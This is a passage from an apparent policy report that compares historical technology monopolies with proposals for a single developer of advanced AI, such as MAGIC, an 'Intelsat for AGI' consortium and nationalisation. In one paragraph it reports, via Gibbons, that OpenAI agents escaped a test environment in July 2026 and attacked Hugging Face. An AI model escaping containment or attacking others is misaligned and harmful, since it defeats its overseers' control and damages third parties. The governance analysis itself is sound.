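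| International air service (plan) | Large airliners and, in Tardieu's version, heavy bombers | None | None | Aircraft, yes; plans to convert them, no | A share of routes and aircraft orders | It never began |
| Intelsat | International civilian satellites | Rockets | 16 years over western Europe in communications satellites | Yes, because launches are visible | Membership, votes, a return on capital | Over a decade, until European rockets, American competitors and undersea cables |
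| Cryptography | Expertise, later exports | Experts, later export licences | 3 months to 6½ years (GCHQ over academics) | Not before publication | Products with weaker keys | About 20 years over research; export limits until 2000 |
| Smallpox virus | Live virus in two laboratories | Surviving samples | Uncertain since scientists made horsepox | Poorly; forgotten vials turned up in 2014 | Vaccine for emergencies | About 40 years so far |

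Seven cases are too few to show which differences between them affected the outcome. For example, both plans for hostile great powers to share an owner failed, while the consortia of friendly governments got started. But the failed plans also came earlier and would have covered most of the world, and we can't tell from four cases which difference mattered. If we reduced each of the five columns before the outcome to a yes or a no, there would be 32 possible combinations (2<sup>5</sup>), and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

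A run of failures also proves less than it seems to. If 45 percent of attempts at a monopoly succeeded, five independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, since 0.55<sup>5</sup> is about 0.05. And these cases weren't independent, because the planners of the 1940s inherited ideas from the aviation schemes and six of the seven cases are from the Cold War.

### A theory based on more cases

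One way to get around the shortage of cases is to ask a narrower question about many more technologies. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe did this by studying which technologies governments can agree to limit. They listed 24 that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and split some by period, for a total of 29 cases.

Their theory starts from a trade-off. Inspectors have to see enough to catch a cheat, but a government won't let them see so much that they learn its other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe think that two features of a technology decide how bad this trade-off is:

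- **Distinguishability** is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how factories make it, where its owners put it, and how fast they could convert it.
- **Integration** is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn a lot about its other weapons and its industry.

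Combining the two features gives four sets of prospects for an agreement:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Moderate, if governments watch from outside or restrict inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Moderate, with intrusive inspections. Example: nuclear technology | Worst, a "dead zone". Examples: cyber weapons, recent drones |

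The best evidence for the theory comes from two negotiations between the same governments. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles. By then the missiles sat in hardened silos and looked unlike the rockets that launched spacecraft. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled the same year, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. General hostility between the two countries can't explain the different outcomes, though they may also have wanted the missile treaty more.

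### Where the theory predicts badly

Vaynman and Volpe studied agreements to limit weapons, not shared ownership, so applying their theory to monopolies stretches it. The theory fits nuclear inspection reasonably well. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, and most governments accepted inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the theory predicts. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw inspection as a way to convince Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

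Nuclear technology had the same two features in 1946, when the talks on a world authority failed. This doesn't contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who claim only that technology matters when other things are equal. Their assumption that nuclear inspections reveal little else is a bigger problem. For the Soviet government of 1946, a survey of its ore and laboratories would have given the United States a list of targets to bomb. The harm from disclosure therefore depended on how secretive the country was, as well as on the technology.

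The theory also has little to tell us about Khan. It concerns what governments will sign, and he simply took the designs.

Aviation is harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe class military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart, but French diplomats in 1932 feared that mechanics could quickly turn airliners into bombers. If the French were right, aircraft were then in the theory's dead zone, where it correctly predicts failure. By 1944 bombers looked quite different from airliners, so the prospects for common ownership should have improved. Governments still rejected it, partly because they no longer needed it for security. A change that makes a limit easier to check can also remove the reason for having a monopoly.

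The data set excludes codes and communication satellites because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely support weapons. Codes would clearly fall in the dead zone. In their account, satellites moved there around 1970, yet Intelsat kept its near-monopoly for several more years. Intelsat didn't need inspectors, and a rival's telephone satellite didn't threaten anyone's survival.

The smallpox arrangement is the clearest exception to the theory. Biotechnology has been in the dead zone since 1953, and the treaty banning biological weapons has serious verification problems, as the theory predicts. Yet two laboratories have held the only official stocks of smallpox for about forty years and have let WHO inspect them, probably because live smallpox virus has very few uses, while biotechnology as a whole has many. Whether a technology falls in the dead zone therefore depends on how broadly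 one defines the technology.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, and governments to refuse inspections that could expose secrets across their armed forces and industries. But an agreement might cover something narrower. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Baker, who thinks verification could be manageable if it concentrates on chips, and Hickey, who wants engineers to make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. A monopoly might also help, because inspectors could treat any work outside it as a violation, as the planners of 1946 wanted to do with mines.

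Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than what AI they possess. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. This advice is unlikely to satisfy people who propose a monopoly, because they usually fear irreversible damage.

### What a small sample hides

People who compare technologies tend to pick famous cases, and cases often become famous because they were dramatic. The atomic monopoly is famous partly because it ended so quickly. The Byzantine Empire kept the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so secret that nobody knows it today, but discussions of AI rarely mention that case. Other successful monopolies may be unknown because their secrets never came out.

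The two plans pose a different problem because neither proposed body ever operated. We can't count the world atomic authority as a monopoly that broke down, or assume that it would have kept the peace.

Nobody can know what would have happened if people had chosen differently, either. The United States rushed to build an atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The article argues that the American project didn't deter Germany and only made atomic weapons arrive sooner. That is plausible, but a slower American project might have left the Soviet Union to build the first bomb, or left both countries without one until relations improved.

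The limited spread of nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to credit an institution with an outcome. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. Many people credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian, gives more credit to pressure from the superpowers and to cost. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes by offering protection and threatening to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. A government that set up similar inspections for AI, without a superpower willing to back them, might be copying the less important part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

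A lot of luck was also involved, according to the essay. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If it had fired, historians would now describe the same arrangements as certain to fail.

### How officials misuse analogies

Even a well-chosen case can mislead the people who use it. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Johnson's advisers decided to send American troops to Vietnam in 1965. He found that they often compared Vietnam with the Korean War, in private as well as in public. The comparison influenced which option they chose because it suggested that American troops could stop a communist invasion, but that attacking too hard might bring China into the war.

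George Ball, a senior State Department official, told his colleagues that the comparison with Korea was wrong, partly because South Korea had had a much more stable government than South Vietnam. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he persuaded almost nobody. Khong explains this with findings from psychology that people tend to choose an analogy for its surface resemblance and then discount evidence that doesn't fit.

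The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May collected similar mistakes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Officials had 1918 in mind when they persuaded President Ford to try to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after reports of paralysis in some people who had been vaccinated.

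Neustadt and May recommend writing down what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed, then listing how the old case resembles the new one and how it differs. They also suggest asking which new facts would change one's mind. These habits would have helped General Groves, who treated the scarcity of uranium as known when it was only presumed.

People can easily find the lesson they want in the failed plan of 1946. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former American nuclear planner blames the plan's failure on the first mover's refusal to "surrender superiority on a promise", and concludes that nobody should ask the United States to freeze its AI development while China continues. Hatz describes the opposite reading by Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union refused because the plan would have locked in American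 dominance. They conclude that a proposal for AI must look fair to the country that is behind. Each reading covers one side of the dispute over who would give up what first, and the case can't show which side AI negotiators should worry about more.

### Is AI enough like the bomb?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of the technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of such comparisons object that AI is useful in almost every industry, software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI changes quickly, experts disagree about the danger, and governments lack a shared shock like Hiroshima.

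*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that comparing AI to nuclear weapons encourages all-or-nothing thinking about harms that may be gradual and complicated. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude weapon changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI increases by degrees. If so, a lead in AI would be much harder to measure. The American atomic monopoly ended on a known date, but people might argue for years about whether an AI monopoly had ended.

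*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) makes three more specific criticisms, one of which is about who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of a company answers mainly to investors.

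Her next criticism, in the same War on the Rocks article, is about custody. The American military aims to keep its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", while AI companies make money by spreading their products widely. She gives the example of OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face. She thinks AI will be much harder to control than nuclear weapons have been.

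Gibbons also objects to calls for a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission advising the U.S. Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI. She recalls that Albert Einstein later regretted signing the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and a possible German programme. His regret is a reason not to assume that a rival is racing, though it doesn't prove that the project was a mistake.

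Gibbons doesn't reject the comparison completely. She argues that if AI is as dangerous as some experts claim, companies should guard it as carefully as governments guard nuclear weapons. She uses nuclear custody as a standard for judging AI companies, which doesn't require the two technologies to be alike.

### What a single case can show

This is close to Hatz's own defence of the comparison. She argues that nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her method favours this conclusion somewhat, since she left out works that made no recommendations for AI, and so the 43 she included could not show how many writers had studied nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. But her argument doesn't depend on the number of works.

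A single case can show that something is possible, such as a leading power offering to give up its monopoly, but not how likely it is to happen again. It can also show the steps by which one event led to another. Historians can check each step against documents, and readers can ask whether the same steps could occur elsewhere. Panda (2026) uses nuclear history this way in *Trust, but P(verify)*. He advises people who want to verify limits on AI to settle the definitions and do the technical work now, even if a treaty seems unlikely, because both proved slow and difficult for nuclear weapons.

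Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project shows that ideas can leak from a closely guarded project, but it doesn't establish how fast other projects would leak. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied the spying and concluded that an AI project with similar security would leak its key ideas at a similar rate. GCHQ, by contrast, kept its work on public-key cryptography from leaking for 27 years, though outsiders discovered the main ideas independently within seven.

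Knowing why a historical case turned out as it did is most useful for deciding what to find out about a new one. The attempt to buy up the world's uranium, for example, failed because the ore was too common and Stalin was willing to pay so much for it. Someone who hopes to control AI through chips can therefore ask how scarce the chips are and how much a determined government would spend to do without them. The answers have to come from evidence about chips, not from the history of uranium.

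## Which proposals for AI rest on these cases?

Writers on AI have used these cases to support very different plans. Some would create a monopoly developer, with a law or treaty against building elsewhere. Others cite the same history but would leave several developers in place. The main plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Who would build | Who would be barred | Who would decide | Main precedents |
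|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AGI programme (2024) | Companies with government contracts | Nobody | The U.S. government | Manhattan Project |
| Public stakes in AI companies (2026) | The existing companies | Nobody | The companies, with the government as a large shareholder | American support for space and telecommunications |
| MAGIC (2023) | One international facility | Everyone else, above a compute limit | Member states, by rules not yet written | CERN, Manhattan Project secrecy, the Montreal Protocol |
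| Allied partnership (2024) | The United States, its allies and companies | Nobody at first | The United States, after consulting the others | The F-35 fighter, the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Open global investment (2025) | One company or several | Nobody by law | Shareholders, within the host government's rules | Ordinary company and property law |
| "Intelsat for AGI" (2026) | Companies under contract to a consortium | Member states, above a compute limit; other states would lose AI trade if they exceeded it | The United States on most questions, a larger majority on major ones | Intelsat |

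### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The call for an American programme came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The top recommendation of the 32 in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the report defined AGI as systems that equal or surpass people in every kind of thinking.

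The Commission took the Manhattan Project as a model for speed and budget. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the AI project's orders priority over others. Groves had also relied on contractors, but the government owned the plants they ran and the material they made. The Commission did not ask for public ownership, and its project would not have had a monopoly, because it did not ask Congress to forbid anyone else to train AI models.

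President Trump's Genesis Mission of November 2025 is similar in this respect. His executive order compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the government's scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers into an AI platform for research. AI companies take part as partners, and the order doesn't restrict what they build for themselves.

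The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that companies invoke the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme to make any restraint on them look unpatriotic. It also argues that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive.

A fully state-run project would be a much bigger step, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers it very unlikely. The government would have to buy the AI companies at market price, which he thinks would cost trillions of dollars, or expropriate them and face a long fight in court and in Congress. It also has little recent experience of running a project that large. It would probably rely on the Defense Production Act, which is designed mainly to give government orders priority, not to take over a company's work.

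### The 2026 dispute over nationalisation

Even so, nationalisation became a political issue in 2026. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, proposed a tax on the largest AI companies, collected in shares, that would give the public half their stock through a national fund. President Trump was also interested in public stakes, and officials in his administration held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

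The argument crossed party lines. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The left was divided too. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that the public should own more than half, since executives who predict that their products will destroy many people's livelihoods can hardly call partial public ownership unfair. A reply in the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), says that employers use AI to cheapen skilled work and would continue to do so whoever owned the shares.

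Some company heads expected the government to go further. Alex Karp of Palantir, a defence software company, predicted full nationalisation within two years (The Next Web, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long thought it might be better if AGI were a government project (Slashdot, *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*). In July, Altman reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and suggested that other leading companies contribute a similar share to a public fund.

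Another objection was that most of the companies were losing huge sums, so a government that bought into them would be bailing them out (Fortune, 2026). Under Sanders's tax, the government would not have to pay for its shares, but the public would still own half of any company that failed.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and direct their models towards democratic values. They say that the founders started both companies because they feared what corporations would do with AI, but that market pressures then took over. The proposal would weaken Belfield's objection about cost, because a company that investors had abandoned would be cheap to buy. But it makes public control depend on a market crash, which could never come,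 or could come only after the dangerous models exist.

Two other contributions disagree about whether the danger of AI calls for public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that society can't leave to a few very rich men. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but adds that outsiders can't tell whether such predictions are sincere or meant to attract investors. His argument about danger is close to the reasoning behind the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whereas the senator is mostly concerned with sharing the wealth.

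Ackerman also attacks a draft law that Anthropic supports, describing it as permission for a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, or do up to $1 billion of damage. This is a hostile reading, because a threshold at which regulators may block a model's release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His wider complaint still has merit, because under such a law the companies would keep both the models and most of the knowledge about them.

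Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns companies outright, from "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He rejects both because they rest on the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, competition is how people find out which ideas work, and officials who part-own AI systems would end up choosing the winners. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

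The history of cryptography gives Thierer some support. GCHQ discovered public-key methods first and made little use of them, while academics and companies turned them into products. But a market mainly tests whether people will pay for something. It is much worse at identifying a product that will work well for years and then cause a disaster, which is the kind of harm Ackerman fears. Thierer's case therefore depends on whether regulators could catch such a product in time.

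Neither side's position settles whether there should be a single developer. If the government owned half of each large AI company, there would still be several competing developers, and anyone else could start another. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also banned private production, which a change in share ownership would not do.

### One facility for the whole world

MAGIC, the plan by Hausenloy and colleagues for one treaty-based facility, includes a ban and two compute thresholds. Training runs above the lower threshold would need close monitoring and regular audits by the national government. Runs above the higher one would be illegal by default outside the consortium. The suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations was already low in 2023. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had used about twenty times as many to train GPT-4, its leading model at the time.

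The facility would work slowly on purpose. Its scientists would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow systems for science and medicine, which the consortium would share among its members. It would move on to general-purpose AI only if its systems proved safe enough.

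Security would be strict. The computers would have no connection to the internet, and each group of scientists would see only part of the work. Scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and a contract barring them from similar work after they left. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific leaders, although this would make the project harder to secure.

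They say much less about who would decide. The plan has no voting rules and no procedure for settling a dispute between the United States and China, both of which they hope will champion it. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises democratic oversight and says world leaders and AI experts would decide when innovation was safe, but it doesn't say what would happen if they disagreed. Hausenloy and colleagues openly set aside political feasibility. They imagine the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and then build a treaty on those bans.

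Their precedents are weaker than their plan needs:

- **CERN**, the European particle physics laboratory, has the world's largest particle collider. But its monopoly is practical, resting on the cost of the machine. No treaty forbids another country to build a bigger one.
- **The Manhattan Project** is their evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. It did hide its work from the public, but not from Soviet spies.
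- **The Montreal Protocol** is the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. It shows that nearly every government can agree to give up a harmful product. Many companies made the substitutes, however, so it created no single producer.

The closest historical match to MAGIC is the proposed world atomic authority, which would have had the exclusive right to do dangerous work while leaving others free to do safe work. Hausenloy and colleagues don't mention it, although its planners had worked out in detail what MAGIC leaves vague, including where to put the plants and what to do if a host country seized one.

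*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) proposes a prohibition first and a shared developer second. (Andrea Miotti also worked on the MAGIC paper.) Countries would immediately pass laws intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for twenty years. International institutions would then keep countries from abandoning the limits. One of these institutions would be a joint laboratory called GUARD, and competing laboratories would be banned.

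This order has an advantage over MAGIC's because the restrictions could start before governments agreed on how to run a laboratory together. But if the negotiations over the laboratory failed, the world would have a ban and no lawful developer.

### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed a consortium that would be easier for the US government to accept. They complained in 2025 that discussions of an international project kept returning to the Manhattan Project or CERN, although people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce, not for war or pure science. They suggested Intelsat as a model instead, because it was a commercial project that also had strategic value.

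They say that AGI would matter far more than satellites, including to armed forces, and that governments have been less involved in developing it. The United States also depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which they think makes a shared project more attractive to it. They don't claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than the others, or that a joint project is the right choice.

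MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founders would include the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence closely: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, have companies essential for making advanced chips. Taiwan does too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

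The founders would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the building, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts it because a project far ahead of its rivals could pause at dangerous moments without being overtaken. MAGIC and MacAskill's consortium would both restrict outside developers, but MAGIC would use its monopoly to go slowly from the start, while the consortium would first use its money to get ahead.

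Ownership of the project would be divided like this:

- the United States, 52 percent
- the eight other founders together, 15 percent
- other countries and companies that invest, 23 percent
- all countries "in good standing", 10 percent, half of it shared equally between countries and half by population.

Votes would depend on ownership share, except that companies would have no votes. A simple majority would be enough for most decisions, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions would include releasing model weights, deploying a model and setting the basic values that developers train into it.

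The two-thirds vote threshold may be weaker than it looks. If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52 percent, would need almost 15 more percentage points, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed for important decisions in the early Intelsat. But if companies bought the whole 23 percent on offer, only the countries' 77 percent would count, and the American 52 would be about 67.5 percent of the vote (52 ÷ 77). The United States could then meet the threshold alone, as it could before the project had sold any of those shares.

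MacAskill may intend the American share of votes to stay fixed at 52 percent, since his summary gives that figure. If he doesn't, the only firm check on the United States is the need for six founders to consent, which his draft treaty omits, requiring only two-thirds of the vote. He calls the whole design tentative and expects many details to be wrong, but the voting rules determine whether the partners would have any real power.

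He also proposes physical checks. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut down the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Intelsat had no comparable checks, and hardly needed them because it ran telephone satellites.

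The summary also differs from the draft treaty in having members ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty would let them train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approved and could check that the model wouldn't be able to do much AI research on its own. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the project could change it.

Countries that stayed out but respected the limit would be in good standing and would get cheap access to some of the project's models, part of its profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members. Forethought's plan would rely on these rewards and on exclusion from trade, whereas the atomic planners relied on owning every mine.

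Like Intelsat's first agreements, the treaty would be interim. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The deadline is an improvement on Intelsat, where the old terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, but the draft doesn't say what would happen if members missed it. Intelsat's European members grew stronger while they waited, whereas partners in an AGI project might grow weaker, since the country with the most control over the first AGI could use it to improve its position before the talks began.

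### CERN for AI, inspection and an allied partnership

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers many plans, most of which would add another developer to the existing ones rather than create a monopoly. Their supporters usually want governments to pool money for computers that no university could afford, as European governments once did for particle accelerators. Belfield notes that the aim may be AI research in general, AI for good causes or AI safety. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering a plan inspired by CERN that would spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years.

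Belfield thinks CERN is a poor model for frontier AI. CERN's physics has little military use, so rival countries can work there together. Frontier AI has both civilian and military uses, and each partner in a joint American and Chinese project would have strong reasons to steal from the other. He considers such a project neither feasible nor desirable.

He proposes four institutions instead. The first is national regulation requiring companies to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it. The second is an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would check whether each country's regulation worked and help to share the benefits of AI. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without certified regulation could not import the best chips. Officials would keep a register of these chips and audit it at random. Future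 chips might stop working unless they regularly received signed permission.

These three institutions would combine licensing, inspection and denial to limit who can build frontier AI. Any company in a certified country could still build it if it followed the rules.

Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together. He bases it on the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from several allied countries. Partners that pay more get more technology, more contracts and earlier delivery. The U.S. government would probably make the decisions, and allies would have the right to be consulted and could leave. They would have less formal power than in MacAskill's consortium. Belfield concedes that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and rising costs.

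He compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate rather than a finding.

The partnership would begin with a pilot alongside existing companies, but a later phase would "fold in remaining projects". If it reached that point, it would be close to a monopoly among the allies. A government could therefore join a limited project and find itself part of a single developer some years later.

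### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes improving the present system rather than replacing it. One or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. This would include rival powers such as China, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 percent. The host government, most likely the American one, would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe products. It would also promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

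Bostrom mainly argues that laws protecting property are old and well tested, whereas a new institution for AGI might fail under pressure. Rich and powerful shareholders around the world would also have a personal reason to defend the company's rights. A foreign government with a stake in the first AGI might be less inclined to race against it.

He has no preference between one company and several. In the version with one company, governments could subsidize the company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. That would make it a practical monopoly without a treaty or any ban on building. In the version with several companies, competition would continue much as it does now.

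Bostrom also claims that his model is fairer than a national project, citing the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a nationalised project belonged equally to all Americans and to nobody else, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of humanity. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92.

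Both numbers describe extreme inequality, and they measure ownership better than control. In Bostrom's example, some shares carry one vote each and others carry 1,000. Founders who held 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, would then have about 91 percent of the votes if everyone else held ordinary shares. He gives these vote counts only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread. But companies often let founders keep control this way, so wide ownership wouldn't guarantee that many people had a say.

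### What governments have adopted

By December 2026 no government had publicly adopted any of the plans for a single developer. Bostrom wrote in 2025 that he knew of no national government or international organisation running its own frontier AGI project.

The United States has moved furthest towards public ownership, though only as a minority shareholder. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. It also cites an estimate that the government had committed about $10 billion, most of it for a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects that the government, which is supposed to be a neutral referee, now has an interest in which companies win. He adds that the administration acted without approval from Congress, which the government had for the 2008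 bank rescue.

In late November, Trump said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia, which designs the most important AI chips, and it was "probably not too late". Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reported no decision. Trump has also said he worries about legal problems, including accusations of insider trading. A 9.9 percent stake, the size of the government's stake in Intel, would give the government a share of Nvidia's profits but no right to choose who may buy its chips.

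Governments have mostly chosen to oversee AI developers. The European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with very large amounts of compute, and China has its own rules on generative AI. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several countries have also set up institutes to test new models. All of these measures are based on the assumption that multiple companies will keep building frontier AI.

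Voluntary accords are weaker still. A company that promises to let outsiders test its models, or to improve its internal controls, keeps its models and its right to train new ones. It can usually break the promise without a legal penalty, and competitors that didn't make the promise aren't bound by it. Supporters of a monopoly may welcome such accords because they give inspectors experience, but a government that wanted a single developer would still have to pass a law to stop all the others.

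## Could a monopoly on advanced AI be established and kept?

A government can enforce a ban on other developers only against people within its reach. To hold off everyone else, monopolists have needed a way to detect rivals, as well as a scarce input, a long lead or a secret that is hard to copy. AI has a better chokepoint than atomic energy had. But the leading AI developers have a much shorter lead, their product is easy to copy, and private companies own most of the industry.

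### Chips compared with uranium

Every developer of frontier AI needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. Firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print tiny circuits with light. Forethought calls what TSMC and ASML provide "currently irreplaceable".

General Groves's attempt to buy up the world's uranium failed partly because governments found more ore once they looked. A rival seeking its own supply of chips would instead have to reproduce the chipmaking machines, build factories around them, and learn to run them without ruining most of the output. Chipmaking is therefore more like uranium enrichment than mining, and it is harder to copy than enrichment. The IAEA's experts thought that most industrialised countries could build a small secret centrifuge plant if they ignored the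 cost, but no country can yet make the most advanced chips without foreign help.

Training leading AI models relies on specific hardware, and fewer suppliers control it than ever controlled uranium. Governments that supervised the sales of TSMC and ASML could slow down any new developer without inspecting its software. Critics of the nuclear comparison tend to overlook this. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) points out that nuclear energy relies on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world, whereas AI is an "amorphous" term for a huge range of uses that are hard to contain. This contrast holds for the uses of AI, but not for the training of leading models.

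The United States does not control this chokepoint alone, however. It owned the rockets that protected Intelsat, but it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips. A war over Taiwan could cut off the monopoly developer's own supply. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race would make such a war more likely.

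A developer that loses access to new chips can also keep using its old ones for years. A power reactor, by contrast, uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by refusing to send more. Export controls on chips therefore limit how fast a rival's computing power grows, but they don't remove what it already has.

Governments may not want to keep the controls in place either. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American chip companies want foreign customers, as encryption companies did in the 1990s. Strict controls also give the Chinese government another reason to fund a domestic chip industry, and nobody knows how long China would need to catch up.

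The shortage of chips seems to hold Chinese developers back. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, later made the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places that model only six to seven months behind the leading closed models, whose owners keep the weights private. Having far fewer chips may prevent a developer from leading, but Zhipu has so far been able to follow closely.

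### What a compute limit would miss

Hausenloy and colleagues would bar outsiders from training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. Epoch AI has estimated how many operations were used to train some well-known models. It also scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests.

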